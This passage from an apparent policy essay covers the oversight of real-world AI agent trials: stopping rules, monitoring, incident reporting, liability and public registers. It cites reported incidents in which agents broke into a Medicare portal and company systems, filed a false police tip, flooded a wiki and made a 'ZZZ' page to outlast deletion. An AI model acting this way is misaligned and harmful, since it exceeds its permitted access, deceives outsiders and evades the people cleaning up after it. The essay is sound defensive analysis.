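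The firm has to test the stop before relying on it. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity. The drill should take place while the agents are working together. In the purchasing trial, staff could halt all 200 copies in the replica environment, then watch the mail server for an hour to check that no email leaves. They should repeat the drill with the automatic stop disabled to time a manual stop.

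The committee also needs to write its stopping rules before stage one, because once the trial is under way, the firm will have money and a product schedule riding on its continuing. All copies should stop automatically if:

- a copy tries to write to an address outside the approved list;
- a message contains private data or a claim about a named competitor;
- a supplier is about to receive a third message;
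- the monitoring system stops working for five minutes, long enough for about 35 messages at the full rate.

Complaints need a different rule, because some people will complain about any unexpected email. The firm predicted that fewer than one recipient in 100 would complain. If the true rate were 1 in 100, stage one would produce three complaints on average, and there would be only about a 3 per cent chance of seven or more. Seven complaints would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the prediction was wrong. The committee could pause at five instead, but at the same 1 in 100 rate there would be about an 18 per cent chance of pausing unnecessarily.

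I would accept the extra false alarms, because a pause delays the firm by a few days, while a missed problem harms people outside it. But staff can learn to ignore frequent alarms, so the stop should be automatic, and the firm should need the committee's agreement to restart.

### The American and Australian guidance

Governments have begun to turn these lessons into advice. In October 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The agencies call advanced AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The table combines the list in their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with details from National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The last column applies each practice to the invented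 trial.

| Practice | What the agencies recommend | In the purchasing trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, and test the controls before use | Agents can write only to listed suppliers |
| 2. Readiness | Define levels of severity, run drills, and let outsiders report problems | Staff answer the telephone number in each message |
| 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's limits, and watch the model, its software, the computer and the network | A live count shows messages per copy and per supplier |
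| 4. Reliable monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and try to defeat the monitors | Staff plant a forbidden test message and time the alert |
| 5. Evidence | Keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and have people check the key facts | The committee keeps its own copy of every message |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop affected agents automatically, and pause similar ones | A serious event in one copy stops all 200 |
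| 7. Recovery | Check the repaired controls before restarting | Staff replay the incident against the new controls |
| 8. Affected parties | Tell those whose systems the agents compromised, and share what happened | The firm contacts affected suppliers |
| 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then share further details voluntarily | The firm finds out beforehand which authorities it must tell |
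| 10. The public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate | The firm publishes an account |

For practice 5, the agencies also suggest checking important facts with models from a different family. This is sensible, because a model from the same family may share the blind spots of the one it is examining. Anthropic says its search for further incidents in its own tests relied partly on Claude, which reviewed 9.2 million records that an earlier scan had flagged. Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe or worse. The result is reassuring, but it would be stronger if another company's model, or people reading a random sample, reached the same conclusion.

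The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, under practice 6, the agencies recommend shutdown policies for failed or sabotaged monitoring as well as for bad behaviour. They also want senior leaders to judge the risks acceptable before anyone starts or resumes a run. This makes the leaders accountable, but they may have a financial interest in continuing, so the invented firm still needs its outside committee.

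The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. They say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, which would cover some open-environment trials. The guidance has no legal force, but the lawyer writing in National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

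NIST, NSA and CISA define an incident as a significant action that an agent took without instructions and that broke its operator's limits. They also define a "near-miss", an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. Their definition of an incident is too narrow for an overseer because it excludes cases where an outsider gave the agent harmful instructions, for example by hiding text in a web page. Stopping rules for the purchasing trial should depend on what happens to suppliers, because a supplier who prepares a false order loses the same amount of money whether the agent made a mistake or obeyed hidden text.

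An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies largely overlooked the organisations affected by rogue agents. By his account, four large developers disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. He has a commercial interest in selling security to such organisations, but he makes the useful point that their logs are harder for an agent to alter than its operator's logs. The invented firm could ask a few consenting suppliers how many messages they received and compare the answers with its own count.

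In November 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Securing AI testing environments*, government advice on testing agents' hacking or cyber-defence abilities, especially when testers have reduced the safeguards. It advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to give it passwords that expire soon and that staff can cancel quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. The centre also warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards, which fits what AISI found in its replays.

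This guidance doesn't cover systems in ordinary use, so it wouldn't directly apply to the purchasing trial. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK have issued more relevant guidance on adopting AI agents. They recommend starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks, expanding gradually and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

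In August, the UK's NCSC added interim advice that organisations should name someone responsible for an agent's operations, monitor higher-risk activity live and be able to halt the agent immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. They should also make it easy for outsiders to see whose agent is contacting them, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. The matplotlib case shows why outsiders need to know this.

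None of this advice limits how fast a trial can grow. An operator could follow all ten American practices and still go from 300 messages to 200,000 in one step. The environmental rules don't set numerical limits either, but Europe's step-by-step principle for genetically modified organisms requires evidence from one release before the next can go ahead.

### Realism and isolation

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic cut live internet access from training or internal evaluations. This protects outsiders from a model whose behaviour its developer doesn't yet understand. It also makes mistakes easier to spot, because if no agent should be online, any outside connection is a reason to stop.

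Critics reply that developers must eventually test systems where they will work. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, draws on Anthropic's experience with that earlier model. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The institute argues that developers should keep testing before deployment but rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated approval.

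I find this argument persuasive for systems that are about to go on sale. If a developer never tests an agent online, the first live test happens when customers start using it, possibly millions of them. A supervised stage of 300 messages would expose far fewer people. But the argument doesn't justify giving every research model internet access. Monitored use inside a company is a middle step between a sandbox and the open web.

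AISI used a simulated company network to clearly distinguish an older model's ability from that of newer ones without attacking a real company. It built the network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

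The simulation also had no real users and no security team responding to the attack, and it was smaller and tidier than most companies' networks. A configuration error gave the models an easier start than the institute intended. An NCSC official therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A simulation for testing a purchasing agent would similarly leave out people such as an irritated sales clerk or a supplier who misreads an enquiry as an order.

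Simulations are more useful for finding bad behaviour than for ruling it out. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat an attack in a sandbox as important evidence even if the model wrote that its targets weren't real, because the models' reasons for believing they were in a simulation were often invalid. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because every simulation leaves something out. So a serious fault in simulation should be enough to stop the invented trial from starting, while a clean simulation should allow only a small first stage.

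Tests can also allow limited internet access. AISI now aims to keep the realism its evaluations need while controlling network access in detail. The purchasing firm can start with the replica listings, move on to suppliers who have agreed to take part, and then let a few agents write to strangers on the approved list. At each step, it should add only the outside contact needed to answer the next question. For example, an agent that has to learn how a real supplier replies needs access only to that supplier's address.

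## After the trial: notification, repair, liability and publication

The invented firm still has obligations to the suppliers after its agents send their last message. It should tell anyone it harmed, repair what it can, pay for the rest and publish what happened. In 2026, AI companies were often slow to tell people, sometimes because they didn't know what their agents had done and sometimes because they knew and waited.

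### Late discovery and late disclosure

The table keeps these two delays apart for four cases.

| Case | Event | Operator found out | Notice to those affected | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
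| Three companies entered during a test (Google) | May | Late July | Date not public | Two to three months | Unknown |
| German-language wiki (OpenAI, according to the finders) | From 24 May | Perhaps 21 June | None publicly known | Perhaps 28 days | No known notice |

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the dates come from documents that the government tabled in parliament. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own statement also puts the discovery in mid-August. Measured in a single time zone, 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email to the agency. The widely repeated figure of 84 days, given in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says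 OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

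In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had asked its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a police page about an unsolved homicide, the model submitted a tip claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description, though the page described no suspect. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the dates from the police statement, which called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, and Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72.

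Although the two totals are nearly equal, the cases need different remedies. Under a rule requiring notice within three days of discovery, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, would have heard at least 26 days sooner, but the Philadelphia police only six days sooner. The police needed Anthropic to monitor the test as it ran, because finding one bad action afterwards is slow. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs.

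Google learned about its case from Irregular, the testing firm whose exercises had also led to the Anthropic incidents. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the affected developers in late July and that Google confirmed the breaches publicly only in September. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, a Google executive said that Google had "ensured the three entities were made aware", but she gave no date, so the three companies may have known long before the public did.

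Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google thought it had no need to disclose the incidents publicly because its Gemini model eventually stopped itself. That is a reason to worry less about the model, but an affected company still needs to know whether someone guessed its password.

The wiki case is the least certain. Outside researchers report on collusion.wiki that they found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, mostly on an old, nearly disused German-language site. They infer that OpenAI staff first visited on 21 June, because visits that day came from internet addresses registered to the company. The agents almost stopped posting a day later. If the inference is right, OpenAI found the problem within a month, but nobody has published any notice from the company to the wiki's administrator.

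### Notices that people can use

OpenAI sent its first email about Medicare at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, to an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia's security team saw it almost 36 hours later, and the agency took the portal offline on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September. The minister responsible admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better, so OpenAI wasn't to blame for the whole delay. An operator should still telephone a named person and keep trying until someone confirms they understand the message.

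The email was also wrong, or at least incomplete, about credentials (passwords and similar keys). In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed any. But according to IT-Online, the company's later statement included credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that believes its passwords are safe has no reason to change them. Kwon is right that early, partial notice is better than silence, but the operator should say which findings are provisional and promptly correct any that prove wrong.

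On 9 October, the Trump administration said that it now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. EU data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authority after becoming aware of it, so the deadline doesn't cover breaches that the organisation hasn't found.

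The invented firm's committee should therefore set a deadline for checking the messages for harm, as well as one for reporting any harm found. Staff could read all 1,070 messages within a week of the last one. At a minute each, this would take about 18 hours. If they found that a message had harmed a supplier, they would have to telephone that supplier within 24 hours.

### Cleaning up

After the Medicare breach, Services Australia's staff and outside testers confirmed the flaw, searched the logs and began repairing the code. OpenAI offered a briefing and evidence, but the agency did much of the work. Some of that work benefited the agency, since a criminal could have used the same flaw.

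Closing an agent's account may not repair all the harm the agent has done. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model broke into a stranger's machine, collected passwords, changed settings to make access easier and saw one person's private information, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. The machine's owner would need to replace the passwords and restore the settings, and someone should tell the person whose information the model saw. Anthropic disclosed the incident in September and says it notified the affected party.

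Late notice makes repair harder because the evidence may be gone. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep security logs for 90 days. The Medicare notice arrived about a week before that period ended. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days would have deleted its January logs months before Anthropic's disclosure.

An operator should stop its agents before anyone starts cleaning up. While the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent created a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. Checking each of the roughly 17,000 edits attributed to agents for just ten seconds would take about 47 hours. The operator should also save a copy of any material before asking anyone to delete it, because the researchers could not recover some of the deleted pages.

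People deceived by an agent need a correction that states which claims were false and who was responsible. If Reddit bans an AI's account, a user who changed their mind after reading its invented life story still doesn't learn that the story was false. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. If detectives had acted on the tip and questioned an innocent person, a correction could not have undone that.

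The hypothetical firm should turn off its agents' ability to send messages but keep the inbox and telephone staffed for 60 days, because suppliers may reply late. It should cancel every enquiry it no longer intends to pursue. Its staff can then delete personal data, once the committee has saved the records it needs to handle complaints.

### Who has to pay

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act makes the developer liable for damage caused during a real-world test, but only under existing EU and national law. It doesn't create a separate compensation scheme or require the developer to buy insurance. EU rules on drug trials protect participants more by requiring each country to have a compensation system, such as insurance or a guarantee.

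The EU has also revised its product liability directive to treat software as a product. Under the new rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But only individuals can claim, so a paper supplier couldn't claim for its staff's wasted time. Individuals can claim mainly for injury, or for damaged property or lost data that they don't use for work.

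That supplier could try suing for negligence. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, it would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss that the law recognises. The last requirement is often the hardest to meet, because courts usually don't compensate financial loss without injury or property damage. One exception covers losses from relying on a careless statement, so a supplier that turned away a customer after an agent falsely confirmed an order might have a claim.

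The claimant also has to know whom to sue. Nobody could have identified the matplotlib agent's operator until he came forward. In the Irregular cases, a court might have to divide responsibility between the testing firm and the model's developer. Constantin argues that the breaches look more like a failure to manage one supplier than four separate losses of control. The organisations the models attacked had no contract with either company and shouldn't have to settle how responsibility is divided before getting help.

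Criminal law is an uncertain substitute. Prosecutors in many countries can choose which cases to pursue, although Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate if a victim files a complaint. Hacking offences also usually require intent, and a company that believed its test was offline could argue that it had none.

Countries adopted the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur protocol, a treaty on damage from modified organisms, in 2010, and it has been in force since 2018. If a modified organism causes significant damage to biological diversity, each member country must require the operator to inform the authorities immediately, assess the damage and respond to it. Depending on national law, the operator can be whoever controls the organism, including its developer or the permit holder. If the operator does nothing, the authority can repair the damage and recover the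 cost from the operator.

An AI version of the protocol would let an authority repair the damage first and then bill the operator, without waiting for a victim to sue. This would suit cases like Medicare, where the damage is measurable and a public agency has already done the repair work. However, the protocol leaves most compensation for private losses to national law, and its threshold of significant damage would exclude a loss as small as one wasted afternoon.

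### Small losses, insurance and deposits

A victim with a good claim may not bring it. Each message in the invented trial costs a supplier about $1.50 in time, which is less than the cost of writing a complaint. Even the original plan could therefore produce no claims, despite its total cost of $450,000.

Lawyers sometimes combine small claims, but they need enough money at stake to justify the work. The EU's system of collective actions protects consumers, so it leaves out suppliers acting as businesses. American law on unwanted telephone marketing allows $500 for each illegal call, even if the recipient can't prove a financial loss. A fixed payment like this can make small harms worth claiming, but lawmakers have to choose the amount carefully. At $500 each, 300,000 emails would come to $150 million, over 300 times the estimated cost to suppliers.

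Insurance is more useful for rare, large losses. California requires companies testing driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. An insurer might refuse to cover a trial unless the operator has working monitoring. But insurers have few past claims to help them price cover for AI agents, and standard American policy wording has included optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. The copies of an agent in a trial also share faults, so a single mistake could produce hundreds of claims at once.

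Insurance doesn't compensate for losses that nobody claims, but a deposit paid before the trial could. The invented firm could pay the committee $2 for every message it plans to send. For the smaller trial, that would be $2,140, against an estimated cost to suppliers of $1,605. Suppliers won't fill in a form to get $2, so the supplier directory could use the money to reduce its members' fees. The original plan would require a deposit of $600,000, which gives the firm a good reason to ask how many messages it needs.

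The committee could hold a further $50,000 (an illustrative figure) for six months to pay for larger losses such as a cancelled sale. This would cover the suppliers on the list, but it wouldn't have helped Services Australia, because nobody had planned a trial involving its portal. Developers could contribute to a common fund for leaks. Oil companies already pay into international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's own cover isn't enough.

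### What the public can see

A public record lets outsiders learn from a trial even if nobody sues. The EU has a register of real-world AI tests, but under Article 71 of the AI Act, only the Commission and the national authorities can see a test's entry unless the developer agrees to make it public. The European Commission's *Annex IX* requires developers to identify the test, the companies involved and the AI system, summarise the test plan, record any suspension or early end, and keep this information up to date.

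The United States is more open about attempts to change the weather. Under a 1971 law, anyone who carries out activities such as cloud seeding must report them to the government at least ten days before starting and again afterwards. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration publishes the reports online.

| | EU register of AI tests | US weather-modification reports | Proposed geoengineering registers |
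| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Developers testing high-risk systems under Article 60 | Anyone modifying the weather in the United States | Researchers planning outdoor experiments |
| What the public sees | Nothing without the developer's consent | The place, dates, methods and materials | The plan, in advance |
| What happens to the results | The developer reports the outcome to the authority | Operators report what they did, but needn't publish scientific findings | Researchers publish them in full |

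The American system is a better model for AI, even though it depends on operators to report honestly. Under it, a resident can find out who released silver iodide nearby and when, but someone who gets a strange email from an AI agent in Europe can't use the EU register to find out whether it came from a test. The proposed geoengineering registers would do more than either system, because the public would learn about failures as well as plans.

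News reports can't replace a register. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that draws on news coverage. Its August entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It doesn't mention Google, which had known about its own case for more than a week but hadn't announced it.

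### Sharing near misses

Near misses are worth publishing because other operators can correct the same fault before it hurts anyone. Irregular built the exercises behind all four of Anthropic's disclosed break-ins, which began in January. If someone had noticed the January case and circulated a one-page warning, other developers could have checked their test machines' internet connections before May. Instead, the public learned about the problem one company at a time. Irregular declined to say whether other clients had the same problem, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

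Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes and close calls from pilots and others, removed identifying details and published the lessons. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI companies would probably report more if they had similar protection, but that protection shouldn't excuse them from telling the people they affected.

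Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a short standard record of each incident. It would list the agent's task and tools, what the agent did beyond its task, the evidence, how staff detected and contained the problem, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions for restarting. Investigators would keep observed actions separate from theories about what the agent intended. Operators now use different terms and count different things, which makes their incidents hard to compare.

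Publishing too much can expose victims to further attacks. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic's October report withheld the names of most organisations at their request, to protect their systems. One incident involved a flaw in a university's server, and too precise a description could have helped a criminal find it. The operator can give the technical details to the victim and the authorities and publish only a summary.

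Secrecy can also spare people embarrassment. Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. He may only have wanted time to fix the portal, but a permanent veto would let either side hide its mistakes. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and a similar limit could apply to delays in publishing incident reports.

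The Mitiga executive who thinks the October 2026 US practices overlook victims notes that they were meant for organisations training or evaluating agents, and that none of the victims he lists was doing either when an agent reached it. He also points out that a developer following the practices would cancel only the passwords and permissions it controls. Victims must deal with any others and search their own systems for whatever the agent left behind.

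His complaint is fair, but his remedies put much of the burden on potential victims. He wants them to monitor agents' behaviour, keep logs for longer and make themselves easy for developers to contact. A government agency might manage this, but a volunteer running an old wiki can't, so the developer should provide a clean-up guide and staff to help. The US standards institute also plans to examine how organisations share information about AI incidents, but has set no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

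A public register entry for the invented trial could fit in a few lines. Every detail here is made up, including the outcome:

> Example Purchasing Ltd ran this trial to learn how paper suppliers respond to an unexpected AI agent. A named manager answers the telephone number listed here. The trial was limited to 1,070 labelled first messages, one per listed supplier, over ten working days, and the agent could not place orders. An independent committee approved the trial and holds a deposit of $52,140. On day 3, an agent wrongly implied that an order was firm. Staff found the message on day 4 and telephoned the supplier within two hours, and the company paid $180 for the supplier's wasted work. In a near miss on day 6, the mail server blocked a message to an unlisted address. The company stopped every copy of the agent and corrected the address list before the committee allowed a restart.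 The company published the reply rate, all complaints and the corrected instructions 45 days after the last message.
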